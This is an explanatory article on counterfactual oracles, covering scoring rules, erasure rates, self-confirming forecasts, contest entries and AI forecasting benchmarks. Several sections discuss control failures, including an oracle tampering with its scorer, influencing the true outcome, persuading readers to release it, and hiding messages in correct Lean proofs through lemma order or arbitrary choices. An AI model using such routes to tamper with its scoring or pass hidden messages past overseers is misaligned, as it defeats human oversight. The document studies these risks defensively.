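In Hudson's scheme, each predictor's reward is its own accuracy score minus the average score of the others. A predictor gains nothing by steering the decision towards a predictable action, because that raises the others' scores as much as its own. Hudson proves that if all the predictors know the true probabilities, the decision maker will take the best action in every equilibrium, meaning every set of forecasts in which no predictor could gain by changing only its own. One decision rule that achieves this judges each action by its most favourable forecast. Under another rule, the decision maker takes an action the predictors disagree about whenever there is one, which makes honesty strictly best for every action. This rule needs no randomisation, but even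 slight errors in the forecasts would make the choice arbitrary. Hudson's other method randomises, but only among actions the decision maker would be willing to take.

Hudson also tested the idea in a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes. Models trained only for their own accuracy learned to steer a simulated user towards predictable actions, and the user's benefit soon stopped rising. The benefit kept rising when models competed against copies of themselves.

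The assumption of equal knowledge matters because a predictor that knows more than its rivals about one action, like the expert with better information about developer A, would gain if the decision maker took that action. Hudson leaves the theory of unequal information to later work.

*The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) finds the same conflict of interest in AI agents whose reported confidence affects whether they get approval for a task. This conflict arises whenever a forecaster has a stake in the decision its forecast informs. Randomising after an erasure removes that stake without a second predictor, but people must then be willing to take poor actions occasionally. Hudson also notes that a system needs more training data the less likely an action is to be taken, which is the difficulty in the funding example.

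### Whether the scorer is secure

All these formulas depend on the scorer computing them correctly. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher who posts as TurnTrout, called this a large assumption in a comment on *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*. The scorer is a physical system, and a very capable oracle might find a way to tamper with it. Turner argued that making the scorer hard to hack has the same problem as locking an AI in a box, because people would still be running a system "looking for ways to hurt you".

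Wei Dai replied by proposing to give the scorer as little to do as possible. It only has to measure the distance between a stored answer and a true value that the answer could not influence. Wei Dai suggested that this was much less risky than letting people decide the correct answer after seeing the oracle's. The argument is strongest for questions like Armstrong's about a share price, where the scorer only has to subtract one number from another and square the result. It is weaker where the scorer needs a trained model to judge how similar two texts are.

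Another commenter answered Turner differently, arguing that ordinary training does not select for tampering, so the issue is what goal the trained system ends up with. Wei Dai then partly changed position. An oracle that wants its answer to be close to the true value behaves just like one that wants the scorer to report a small loss, as long as neither tampers with anything, so the two get the same scores. Even the first kind of oracle might try to break out and change the true value, for example by moving the share price. Wei Dai concluded that training would have to produce an oracle that acts as if it had no influence on the target even when it does, which would be "a rather unnatural kind of agent".

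## Choosing a time limit so that the truth arrives before scoring

The scorer has to reward a counterfactual oracle before the episode ends, so people have to choose a time limit, T, by which the scorer will know the outcome or have an estimate of it. Promising a later reward does not help. An oracle that optimizes only for the current episode will not respond to the promise, and if an oracle does respond, it is planning for the long term, which the design is supposed to prevent.

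The deadline should also leave time for news of the outcome to arrive. A database may record an event the same day but take longer to confirm that one did not happen. Dropping questions with no recorded outcome then makes the event look too likely, just as ignoring abandoned trials made a treatment look too effective. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a training system that could have this bias. It gives AI models about 500 questions each evening, looks up the outcomes the next evening, and does not score questions whose outcomes it cannot find.

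### Contest entries, from weeks to years

Many of the questions about the future in the *Contest* thread would resolve within months. In the Metaculus entry, the oracle forecasts every question on the site that is due to resolve before a set date. The episode has to stay open until the slowest question resolves, so a single two-year question would keep it open for two years even if 50 others resolved within a month.

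The former Good Judgment Project forecaster proposed a list of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a foreign leader would still be in office at the end of the year. The oracle gives a probability for each, and its reward depends on its Brier score, which is the average squared difference between its probabilities and the outcomes, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. After an erasure, people would wait for the deadlines, check the outcomes, and then uncover the oracle's probabilities to calculate its reward. Uncovering them weakens the protection, because people read the answer before the oracle gets its reward. A program could calculate the reward instead.

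Another entrant wanted to predict the vote of a citizens' assembly, in which 100 randomly chosen people meet for two days every fortnight to discuss a law. Ten meetings would take about five months.

One low-bandwidth entry avoids some of the waiting. It asks whether an earthquake of a certain size will strike a certain area within a set period. If the oracle answers no, the operators shut it down at once without a reward. If it answers yes, they wait to see whether the earthquake happens, then give it a reward of 1/p − 1 if it does and −1 if it doesn't. With p set at 20%, the rewards are 4 and −1, so the oracle does best by answering yes only when the chance of an earthquake is above 20%.

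Other entries would take years to score. One asked a low-bandwidth oracle which of several private prison companies would do best at preventing serious reoffending. The scorer would take the prisoners released over the next four years and calculate their reoffending rate at the end of the eighth year. Since a low-bandwidth oracle earns its reward from answers that people read, every episode would last eight years. Another entry asked what was most likely to kill the entrant in the next ten years.

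The arms-control entry asked a counterfactual oracle to draft a nuclear treaty, and suggested scoring the draft by the number of countries that signed it. Negotiations could take years, but waiting longer would not make the question work. No government sees an erased draft, so the draft can't affect the number of signatures. The entry about life extension has the same flaw.

### Why people must not ask again after an erasure

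People also have to wait for the outcome before putting the same question to another oracle. Otherwise, as Armstrong and O'Rourke pointed out, the first oracle predicts E(F | E₁) instead of E(F | E₁, E₂). The gap between the two can be large, because

E(F | E₁) = ε · E(F | E₁, E₂) + (1 − ε) · E(F | E₁, not E₂).

With ε at 1/100, the second term has 99% of the weight, so the first oracle is almost entirely predicting a world in which people read the second oracle's forecast.

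One forum user could not see what harm this would do. In their example, a person will succeed at something unless an oracle tells them they will fail. The second oracle is rewarded only if both answers are erased, and the person succeeds in that case, so it predicts success. The person would then succeed whether or not they read the second oracle's answer, so the first oracle predicts success too.

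This works only because a forecast of success doesn't change the outcome. Armstrong and O'Rourke's paper includes an experiment in which forecasts do change it. They trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies. A company earns a fixed baseline profit if nobody reads its forecast, and 70% of that baseline plus 60% of the forecast if people do.

Suppose a company has a baseline profit of 6. A counterfactual oracle used correctly answers 6, and when people read this, the profit rises to 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. If people consult a second oracle after an erasure, it also answers 6. The first oracle predicts a 99% chance that people will read that second answer, so its own best answer is 0.01 × 6 + 0.99 × 7.8 = 7.78. When people read 7.78, the profit rises to 8.87.

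If people keep asking until they get an answer they can read, someone always ends up reading a forecast. Each oracle then gives the answer o for which o = 4.2 + 0.6o, which is 10.5. This prediction is self-confirming, and the baseline of 6 no longer appears. That does little harm here, but the same process could be dangerous for the bank in the newspaper example. If the chance of a run were 65% without any forecast, enough retries would push both the forecast and the real chance towards 90%.

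The forum user also pointed out that there is little reason to break the rule. Two oracles with ε at 1/100 leave people without an answer once in 10,000 questions. A single oracle with ε at 1/10,000 does the same, and its answer is still a forecast of a world where nobody reads an answer.

### What the wait costs

Suppose people ask one question a day, with an erasure probability ε of 1/100, and after an erasure they ask nothing related until the outcome arrives T days later. On average they read 99 answers before each erasure, so a cycle takes 99 + T days. They therefore get an answer on 99/(99 + T) of all days, and the oracle receives 365/(99 + T) scores a year. The table compares this with an erasure probability of 1/10.

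| Horizon | Days answered, ε = 1/100 | Scores a year, ε = 1/100 | Days answered, ε = 1/10 | Scores a year, ε = 1/10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 93% | 3.4 | 56% | 23 |
| 30 days | 77% | 2.8 | 23% | 9.4 |
| 1 year | 21% | 0.8 | 2% | 1.0 |
| 8 years | 3% | 0.12 | 0.3% | 0.12 |

Erasing answers more often gives the oracle much more feedback when the time limit is a week, but hardly any more when it is a year. Only one erased question can be open at a time, so the oracle can receive at most 365/T scores a year, where T is the time limit in days.

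People can get more scored forecasts from each erasure by putting many questions into one episode. With 500 questions an episode and a 30-day horizon, the scorer would check about 1,400 forecasts a year. These would still arrive in about three batches, and a single surprise, such as a war, could spoil most of the forecasts in a batch.

Users can also ask about unrelated matters while they wait, although it may be hard to decide what is unrelated, since a forecast of interest rates could affect almost any share price. A commenter in the *Contest* thread suggested "erasure insurance" for users who depend on regular answers, which would compensate them when they have to stop. It should be cheap when the horizon is short, since erasures are rare.

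### Learning from rare scores

In a forum discussion of the design, Michaël Trazzi worried that an oracle with a small ε would learn extremely slowly. Until it had learned, it would give more or less random answers, and one might happen to persuade the people reading it to release the oracle. Another commenter thought the chance of producing such a message by accident was infinitesimal. That seems right for long texts, but the oracle would still learn slowly. At the rate in the table for 30-day questions, 500 scored episodes would take 177 years.

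Trazzi also thought that giving zero reward when people read the answer could mislead a system that learns from its own record. Suppose it has answered 50 in 20 episodes, and the one time its answer was erased, it earned −4. It has also answered 90 in 20 episodes, and that answer was never erased. The average reward is −0.2 for 50 and 0 for 90, so 90 looks better, although nobody has checked it. Skipping the learning step whenever people read the answer would solve this. Trazzi agreed that this would work, but reported that Armstrong thought a zero reward would either have the same effect as skipping or merely slow the learning.

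To speed up learning, a commenter suggested training the oracle on existing data first, then using erased episodes to keep it up to date. Trazzi accepted this too, but considered it ordinary training followed by use. The later erasures make it different because, as Christiano argued, the oracle cannot predict which of its live answers will be scored.

Researchers have since trained many forecasting models on questions with known outcomes. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) used about 50,000 questions, plus 2,000 from Metaculus. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026), every model trained with a proper scoring rule had a better Brier score than the original model on 965 new questions, and its probabilities matched the actual frequencies more closely. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that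 earlier work of this kind improved Brier scores by 5–10%, but warns that too much training can push forecasts towards 0% or 100%.

Past outcomes suit a counterfactual oracle because they were settled before it existed, so it could not have influenced them. But a model's general training data may include the outcome, in which case the model is reproducing it instead of forecasting it. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, therefore recommends testing models on questions that were still open when the models were trained.

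Other work gets more training out of each outcome. *AlphaBet* (2026) has a model forecast the same question on several dates and adds up the scores. *Future-as-Label* (2026) has a model make four separate attempts at each question and reinforces the attempts that score above the average of the four.

*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* also found that the Brier score alone gave a weak training signal on hard questions with open-ended answers. The formula 2oI − o², which rewards an oracle for naming an answer and its probability, shows why. An oracle whose best answer has a probability p of being right can expect a reward of p², so improving from a 10% chance to a 20% chance raises the expected reward only from 0.01 to 0.04. The paper added a point for each correct answer. With that bonus in this formula, the same improvement would raise the expected reward from 0.11 to 0.24.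 The bonus does not depend on the stated probability, so honest reporting is still best.

### Scoring before the outcome is known

When the true outcome is years away, people can score the answer against something that will be available sooner, but the oracle will then predict that instead.

In Wei Dai's low-bandwidth entry "Consequentialist", the oracle picks a course of action from a list, people carry it out, and judges rate the consequences after a set time. If that time is one year, the oracle will pick whatever looks best then, even if most of the harm comes in the fifth year.

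For the goal of lowering the risk of nuclear war, the arms-control entry suggested basing the reward on how far Metaculus's median forecast moved on a suitable question. A median can also replace the outcome when scoring an ordinary forecast. If people ask about an event in 2036, for example, they could score the answer against the Metaculus median next month. Say the median is now 40% and the oracle has evidence that the real chance is 70%, but there is only a 10% chance that other forecasters will find this evidence within the month. The oracle's best answer is the expected median, 0.1 × 70 + 0.9 × 40 = 43%. That answer would leave out most of what the oracle knows, and people could have learned nearly as much from the current median.

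Market prices have a similar problem when researchers use them to train models. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* describes training on market prices instead of outcomes as trading variance for bias. If an event has a 30% chance, its outcome will be either 0 or 1, and a model needs many outcomes like this to learn the right probability. A market price of 35% is much less noisy, but it teaches the model to answer 35% instead of 30%.

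One contest entrant proposed asking several oracles the same questions and rewarding them partly for agreeing with each other. On questions with no checkable outcome, any answer they all settled on would earn that reward, whether or not it was true. It is much safer to compare an oracle with other forecasters after the outcome is known. Metaculus's peer score does this by subtracting the other forecasters' average score from a forecaster's own. A hidden answer cannot change what other people predict, so subtracting their average does not change the oracle's best answer.

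Forecasts can also be scored on whether they are consistent with each other, which doesn't require waiting for the events. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) gave AI models sets of logically related questions. A model that gives an event a 50% chance and its opposite a 60% chance, for example, has made a mistake. The more consistent models tended to have better Brier scores, with a correlation above 0.9 for some checks. The researchers then built a forecaster that adjusted its answers to make them consistent. It did better on the checks used for the adjustment but not on others, and its forecasts were no more accurate. Consistency therefore seems useful for comparing forecasters but a poor thing to reward, because an oracle could get a perfect score with probabilities that are consistent with each other but don't match the real world.

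### Events that would disable the scorer

Two of Wei Dai's entries ask a counterfactual oracle to predict future news articles and crimes, so that people can prevent disasters. Wei Dai noted that the oracle would never predict a disaster severe enough to disable it or its scorer, and that this might give people "a false sense of security".

Let D be the event that something destroys the scorer before it can pay. In that case the oracle gets the same reward, c, whatever it answered. Its expected reward after an erasure is

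P(not D | E) · E[S(F, o) | E, not D] + P(D | E) · c.

Only the first term depends on the answer, so with squared error the best answer is E(F | E, not D). Suppose there is a 5% chance of a major earthquake, and a 4% chance of one that also destroys the scorer. Out of 100 cases, the scorer survives in 96, and an earthquake happens in 1 of those, so the oracle puts the chance of an earthquake at about 1%.

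A commenter suggested rewarding the oracle in two steps. Immediately after an erasure, the scorer gives the reward that the answer would earn if an attack succeeded. If the scorer is still working at the deadline and no attack has occurred, it adds or subtracts the difference between that reward and the correct one. The oracle's total reward is then correct in either case.

Wei Dai thought this might work if programmers could make the oracle maximize its reward directly, but not if they trained it on its results. Training can use only scores from cases in which no attack succeeded. But Wei Dai then noticed that a trained oracle would still predict failed attacks, which could serve as a warning. The warning could be very faint. If there is a 10% chance of an attack and nine attacks in ten succeed, a failed attack happens in 1% of all cases. The scorer survives in 91% of cases, so the oracle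 gives a failed attack a probability of about 1.1%.

The commenter's other proposal may work better with a trained oracle. People ask the oracle to predict how much they will spend on protecting the scorer, an amount they choose at random after an erasure. Suppose they choose strong or weak protection with equal probability, and the scorer survives 99% of the time with strong protection but only 50% of the time with weak. Strong protection will account for 66% of the cases that get scored, so the oracle's best answer is a 66% chance of strong protection. People know the actual chance is 50%, so they can infer from the difference that weak protection is about half as likely to keep the scorer running. This method reveals only dangers that the extra protection would reduce. If a disaster would destroy the scorer either way, the oracle answers 50%, just as it would if there were no danger.

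### How well AI systems forecast dated questions

By late 2026, the best AI systems could forecast dated questions about as well as the best human forecasters. Metaculus runs regular tournaments in which AI systems and professional forecasters answer the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by an average of 0.26 points a question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was 20 points. On yes-or-no questions, that gap means the AI team gave about 18% less probability than the professionals to what actually happened. In the summer of 2026, four of the ten professionals still individually beat every AI system. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) noted in August that AI systems held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus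 competition.

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. In *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, the institute estimated that AI would match superforecasters in November 2026. By July, its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were already statistically indistinguishable from them. But the institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to compare AI and human forecasts on different questions. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, objected that the institute was measuring improving AI systems against a frozen human baseline.

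Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, raised a problem that matters more for oracles. Half the ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and forecasters can see the current price or crowd forecast. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none clearly beat it after Dominus corrected for multiple comparisons. On a scale where always answering 50% scores 50, ForecastBench's own test models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have scored about 71. If an oracle can only match a public price, people could read the price instead and avoid the erasures and the waiting.

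Most of this evidence concerns short horizons. Han and colleagues' models improved over successive rounds of training, but the questions resolved the next day. ForecastBench publishes its first rankings about 10 days after a system enters and its main rankings after 50.

The evidence about forecasting over longer horizons comes mainly from people. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about long-term risks, including nuclear war and pandemics. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, a small sample that covers only about three years. For AI systems, Paleka and colleagues have published 3,000 consistency checks built from questions that resolve by 2028. Researchers will then be able to compare the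 models' consistency with their accuracy over several years.

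## Judging whether the answer stays useful once people read it

A counterfactual oracle can be right in every case the scorer checks and wrong in every case where people rely on it. Its best answer is E(F | E), the expected value of the target if nobody reads the answer. Once people have read the answer, o, the target may have a different expected value, E(F | not E, o). The difference is

gap = E(F | not E, o) − E(F | E).

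The gap is positive if reading the answer raises the target and negative if reading lowers it. Better training, a different scoring formula or a different erasure probability does not close the gap, because it comes from people reading the answer.

### The experiment with 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke's example of imaginary companies shows how large the gap can be. If nobody reads the forecast, the first company earns 25, the second 24, and so on down to 0 for the last. The network that predicted these profits had one hidden layer of 128 neurons and learned only from erased episodes.

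Under the profit rule, a company whose forecast people read earns 70% of its baseline, b, plus 60% of the forecast. An accurate counterfactual oracle answers b, so the company earns 1.3b, a gap of 0.3b. The company with a baseline of 6 earns 7.8, a gap of 1.8.

The network's error on erased answers fell to zero during training, but its error on read answers did not. Under the rule, the squared error for each company is (0.3b)², or 0.09b², and the average of b² over the whole numbers from 0 to 25 is 212.5. The average squared error on read answers therefore settles at 0.09 × 212.5, or about 19, however long training lasts.

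An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of answers that people read would not have this error. Its best answer would be the self-confirming forecast, which is 1.75b for every company, or 10.5 for the one with a baseline of 6.

How much the gap matters depends on what the reader wants to know. A tax office that added up the counterfactual oracle's forecasts would expect total profits of 325, when the companies would actually earn 422.5. But an investor looking for the most profitable company would still pick the right one, because multiplying every profit by 1.3 leaves their order unchanged. Armstrong and O'Rourke want questions for low-bandwidth oracles to have a similar property. They call a question "top answer preserving" if the best answer on the list stays the same whether or not the oracle gives an answer.

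### Estimating the gap

Armstrong and O'Rourke knew the gap because they wrote the rule for how profits respond. With real readers, the gap has to be estimated. In *When Predictions Shape Reality*, Fybish and Susnjak (2026) review 84 works on predictions that change outcomes and offer a rough method for rating a prediction. They rate it low, medium or high on how strongly it changes what it predicts, and again on how serious the consequences of that change are. Forecasts of earthquake aftershocks are low on both. Credit scores are high on both, because a poor score can raise a borrower's interest rate and so make default more likely. They acknowledge that the ratings are subjective.

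A more direct method is to withhold predictions from some people and compare their outcomes with everyone else's. Fybish and Susnjak note that this raises ethical problems, especially in medicine. A counterfactual oracle already does something similar, since every erasure withholds an answer. If its erased answers have proved accurate, people can estimate the gap by recording what happens after they read the answers that weren't erased and averaging F − o. They should keep these records out of the oracle's training, or it will start to learn the self-confirming answer.

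Past records can mislead if the next answer is a surprise. Suppose a restaurant owner asks for a forecast of next year's sales. A predicted fall of 5% might change very little, but a predicted fall of 60% might persuade the owner to close, and sales would then be zero. Before asking, the owner could write down a low, a middling and a high answer and consider what they would do after reading each one.

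Sometimes no forecast can be right once people have read it. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a simplified example about Covid-19. The government imposes social distancing if the forecast chance of a wave of infections is above 50%. Distancing always prevents the wave, which otherwise always comes. Publishing a forecast above 50% therefore makes the actual chance 0%, and publishing any other forecast makes it 100%, so no published forecast can match the actual chance.

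Their solution is to forecast the outcome separately for each action. A wave is certain without distancing and impossible with it, and both forecasts stay true whoever reads them. Boeken and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions about how people react, this works only if the forecast has no effect on the outcome except through the action. If the forecast frightens citizens into staying at home before the government decides, the forecast for "no distancing" will overstate the chance of a wave.

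The same approach can close the gap for a counterfactual oracle, provided the government is willing to go without distancing if the forecast for "no distancing" is erased.

### Targets that readers cannot change

For a mathematical proof, the gap is nil. A valid proof remains valid when people read it.

The gap between what happens if people read the answer and what happens if they don't is close to nil for questions about an earthquake itself. An evacuation can't stop the ground from shaking, but it can greatly reduce the number of deaths, so a question about deaths has a large gap. Fybish and Susnjak make a similar distinction for hurricanes, where a forecast can save many lives without changing the storm's path.

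### Warnings: the "Pre-crime" entry

In Wei Dai's "Pre-crime" entry in the *Contest* thread, people ask a counterfactual oracle to predict crimes so that they can prevent them. After an erasure, a program compares the predictions with a database of the crimes that occurred. Police don't need to make any special commitment, because they carry on without the forecast.

Here people want the gap to be as large as possible. Suppose the oracle lists 100 burglaries for the coming week and gives each a 60% chance. In an erased week, about 60 of them happen. In a week when police read the list and watch the addresses, perhaps 15 happen. The gap is about −45, meaning the warning prevented about 45 of the listed burglaries.

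In the weeks when police read the list, 85 of the oracle's 100 predicted burglaries never happened, so anyone who looked only at those weeks would think the oracle was inaccurate. Levmore (2026), in *Capital Markets and Oracles*, describes this problem for human forecasters, who can lose credibility when people heed their warnings, and suggests testing them on predictions that nobody hears. Erasures provide this test, but with one question a week and an erasure probability of 1/100, one occurs only about once every two years.

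The figure of 45 may also exaggerate the benefit. Burglars who see police outside one house may choose another, so people should compare all burglaries in read and erased weeks, including those not on the list. But a police force known to use the oracle may deter some burglars even in erased weeks, and the comparison would miss that benefit.

Forecasting a bad outcome can help prevent it or help cause it. Fybish and Susnjak contrast two kinds of hospital prediction. When a model predicts that a patient will probably have to return to hospital, staff can arrange follow-up care that prevents it. But doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment from a patient because a model predicts that the patient will probably die, and the patient then dies.

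The second case shows that a small gap can still be harmful. Suppose a counterfactual oracle correctly predicts that patients of a certain kind have a 90% chance of dying under normal treatment. If doctors respond by withdrawing treatment and all these patients die, the forecast is off by only 10 percentage points, but one in ten of them would have lived with treatment.

### Prices that many people trade on

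Suppose a share costs $1,200 today and a counterfactual oracle predicts a price of $1,260 in a month. If one small investor reads the answer and buys a few shares, the price will hardly change and the forecast remains useful. If traders across the market read it, they may push the price to about $1,260 within minutes. Anyone who buys after that has little to gain, and the price a month later may be quite different from the forecast.

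Even the direction of the gap can be hard to predict. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, point out that a trusted forecast of rising prices makes people buy and a forecast of falling prices makes them sell, so either forecast can come true. A counterfactual oracle has no reason to prefer either one, but its readers can still move the price. Levmore describes the opposite effect. If a famous investor avoids private equity funds, which mostly buy companies that are not publicly traded, other investors may withdraw their money too. The funds can then pursue only their best opportunities, so their returns rise.

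One contest entry proposes a way to warn investors when a forecast is no longer accurate enough to use. The investors read one oracle's predictions of a series of future prices and start trading on them. A second counterfactual oracle then chooses a time, t, to send them an alert. If there is no erasure, they receive the alert at t and discard the remaining predictions. If there is an erasure, they receive no alert, and at the end of the episode they enter the time, t*, when they think their own trading had made the predictions too inaccurate to use. The second oracle's reward is −(t* − t)², so if it chose day 10 and the investors enter day 12, its reward is −4.

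If the predictions failed gradually, investors could notice without the second oracle by comparing each day's price with the prediction. The second oracle's alert would be more valuable if the predictions were likely to fail suddenly, since it could arrive before the investors lost money.

### Asking again after reading: the "Debate prep" entry

Wei Dai's "Debate prep" entry deals with the gap by asking the same question repeatedly. A campaign team asks a counterfactual oracle to predict the video, audio or transcript of a coming debate. The team uses the prediction to prepare its candidate, then asks again, and repeats this until the candidate consistently wins the predicted debate or an erasure occurs. In *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!*, Armstrong praised Wei Dai for "an interesting iterated Oracle idea", which may be this one.

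Suppose the first transcript shows the candidate losing an argument about taxes. The team reads it and prepares a better reply, which makes the transcript out of date. The team then asks again, and the second answer predicts how the debate would go if nobody read that second answer. Because the team has already read the first one, the new transcript includes the better reply and the opponent's response to it. Each round accounts for the preparation so far and shows the team what to work on next.

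If the third answer is erased, the team stops asking, and the candidate goes into the debate with two rounds of preparation. A program then compares the hidden transcript with the real one. With an erasure probability of 1/100, the team has a 90% chance of getting through ten rounds without an erasure.

The other stopping rule is harder to apply because a transcript shows only one way the debate might go. A predicted win could mean a 95% chance of winning or a 55% chance. To avoid this problem, the team could also ask for the probability that a named opinion poll will show the candidate won, and stop once that probability is high enough.

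Rubi and Johannes warn that asking the same question repeatedly can lead to a self-confirming prediction, even when people have read every earlier answer. If investors always react to the latest forecast, the successive forecasts for the company with a baseline of 6 are 6, 7.8, 8.88 and 9.53, approaching 10.5. The gap to 10.5 shrinks by 40% each time, so the forecasts become more accurate as they move away from the baseline.

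This is less of a problem in "Debate prep", because the team wants to change the outcome and can drop any preparation that makes the predicted debate go worse. With a share price, nobody is guiding the process towards a good result. The debate method could also fail if the opponent has an oracle, since each side's new preparation would make the other side's latest transcript outdated.

### A short test before asking

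People can judge most questions by answering three others first:

1. Who will read the answer?
2. What will they change because of it, and could that affect the target?
3. Do they want a forecast, a warning or a piece of finished work?

Suppose a health service wants to ask how many people will be in hospital with flu in January. If only the managers who plan staffing read the answer, they may hire more nurses, but this will not affect how many people catch flu, so the oracle's answer will serve as the forecast they want.

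If ministers also read the answer and start a vaccination campaign, fewer people will need hospital care than it predicted, and managers who rely on the original number will hire too many nurses. The health service could instead ask for two forecasts, one with a campaign and one without, and commit to choosing between the two policies at random after an erasure.

The health service might also ask the oracle to predict the leaflet its own writers would produce for the campaign. Once the staff have read the prediction, they may never write their own leaflet, but the predicted one is finished work, so they can still print it if it is good enough.

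## Questions whose answers a computer can check at once

A computer can check some answers as soon as the oracle gives them, for example by going through a proof line by line or by running a program and checking its output. Nobody has to wait for an event, and the result is the same whether or not anyone has read the answer, so these questions pass the first two tests more easily than any forecast.

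The reward formula also changes slightly for these questions, because there is no outside target to look up. Let V(o) be 1 if the checker accepts the answer o and 0 if it does not. The expected reward is then ε · V(o), so every answer that passes earns the oracle the same expected reward.

Because checking is quick, people can use a much higher erasure probability. If ε is 1/2, they lose half the answers, but they can ask again immediately and need two attempts on average. The rule against asking again is unnecessary here, because a second proof cannot change whether the first is correct. At that rate, a program that posed 10,000 problems overnight would score about 5,000 answers, while a daily 30-day forecast with ε at 1/100 yields about three scores a year.

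### The entries and their scoring

James Giammona proposed asking a counterfactual oracle to prove an important theorem, perhaps one that would solve a Millennium Prize problem. The oracle would write its proof in a language such as Lean, so that a computer could check every step. The loss would be 0 if the software accepted the proof and 1 if it did not.

Another entry in the *Contest* thread gives +1 for a correct proof, minus infinity for a false one and 0 if the oracle runs out of time. The infinite penalty is a mistake, because even a tiny chance of an error or a hardware fault makes it better to stay silent. With a finite penalty of k, the oracle should answer when its chance of being right is above k/(1 + k), which is 90% for a penalty of 9. Giammona's rule treats a false proof and no proof alike, so the oracle loses nothing by submitting its best guess. Such guesses do little harm,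 since people can run the checker themselves before they open an answer.

Giammona also suggested asking the oracle for a game-playing program. After an erasure, the program plays a specified opponent, and the oracle gets a reward of 1 if the program wins more than half the games. In a match of 100 games without draws, a program only as good as its opponent would pass 46% of the time. The oracle also gets the same reward whether the program wins 51 games or 99. Giammona's alternative, scoring the program by a rating, avoids this second problem.

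A third kind of question asks for a short program that reproduces a given string of data. The oracle gets a large negative reward if the program fails or does not finish in time. Otherwise, the reward is inversely proportional to the program's length. The scorer only has to run the program and measure its length, so it does not need to know the shortest possible program.

One entrant would check the oracle's answer against data from five years earlier, when researchers gave various treatments to 100 mice with cancer and recorded how long each lived. The oracle must write a program that reads a plain-language description of a mouse, its cancer and its treatment, and estimates its survival. The score depends on accuracy for those 100 mice and on the program's length, which stops the oracle from submitting a copy of itself.

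If the oracle has seen the records, rewarding short programs may favour a lookup table that would be useless for a new mouse. A table of 100 lifespans, each up to 1,023 days, takes only 125 bytes. A program that can interpret descriptions of tumours would be far longer, so the table could score better on both accuracy and length. The entrant could prevent this by showing the oracle the records of 50 mice and scoring its program on the other 50.

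A related entry asks for a program that takes one minute to estimate how well a machine learning system will perform after a month of training. The scorer has to wait a month to check the estimate, unless people have already done the training.

Checkers for other goals are harder to write. One entrant wanted an oracle to find a question that would make another oracle "behave badly", scoring +1 for success and −1 for failure. A program would need a definition of bad behaviour to score this. Giammona considered asking for new patterns in existing astronomical data, but admitted having no automatic way to judge whether a pattern was new or trivial.

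### What erasure still adds

When a check is quick, people could get most of the protection without erasing any answers. They could score every answer, give the oracle its reward, shut it down and only then read the answers. Readers could not affect the reward, because the oracle would already have received it.

Erasure matters more when the check takes time. In the entry about a month of training, a low estimate might persuade people to cancel the training. Erasing the estimate ensures that the scorer compares it with a training run the estimate did not influence.

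Neither method determines which correct answer the oracle gives. A plain proof earns the same reward as one that also contains a message to its readers. Erasure removes any reward for influencing readers, but it gives the oracle no reason to leave the message out. If training has given the oracle some other goal, the oracle can pursue that goal by choosing among correct answers, without losing reward.

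### Messages hidden in correct proofs

One entrant suggested selling an oracle's proofs to pay for AI safety research, and assumed that a correct proof in a formal language could not hide a message. Armstrong replied that this was never safe to assume, because he could easily hide messages in a correct proof by adding unnecessary lemmas (intermediate results), and people would struggle to tell which steps the proof needed.

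Another commenter wanted an estimate of how much information a long proof could hide, based on how many of its details are arbitrary. For example, twenty lemmas that do not depend on each other can appear in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, so their order alone could encode any 12-letter word.

AI systems now write proofs with far more room than that. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) describes a proof by Anthropic's models that runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean. If one line in a thousand involved a free choice between two options, those choices could encode over 2,000 characters of hidden text.

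The entrant proposed using a separate oracle to detect hidden messages. Someone asked how to get training examples for it without first running a dangerous oracle. Researchers could make examples by hiding their own messages in proofs, but the detecting oracle would then find only messages similar to those.

People who only want to know whether a theorem is true can also avoid the problem by not reading the proof, since the checker's verdict is enough. The same entrant applied this idea to lost bitcoin wallet passwords. The oracle receives a wallet's address and generates a password, and a program pastes it in without anyone seeing it. Armstrong accepted this as a low-bandwidth entry in spirit, although the list of possible passwords is enormous.

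### Demanding the shortest proof, or the first in order

Mathematicians usually want to read a proof, so commenters looked for ways to give the oracle less choice over which proof it writes. Gurkenglas suggested accepting only the shortest proof of the theorem. The oracle would also have to prove to the checker that no shorter proof exists, and people would never see that second proof.

The second proof could be much harder than the first. There are about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings shorter than a proof of 1,000 bits, and the oracle has to rule out all of them. Another commenter proposed running several oracles and keeping the shortest proof any of them finds. This is easier, but it shows only that the other oracles found nothing shorter, and the chosen proof may still contain a message.

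A question can reward short answers, as the one about reproducing a string does, without requiring proof that an answer is the shortest possible. Adding a 100-character message to a 200-character program would cut the reward by a third. This discourages an oracle that cares only about its reward, but one with another goal might accept the loss.

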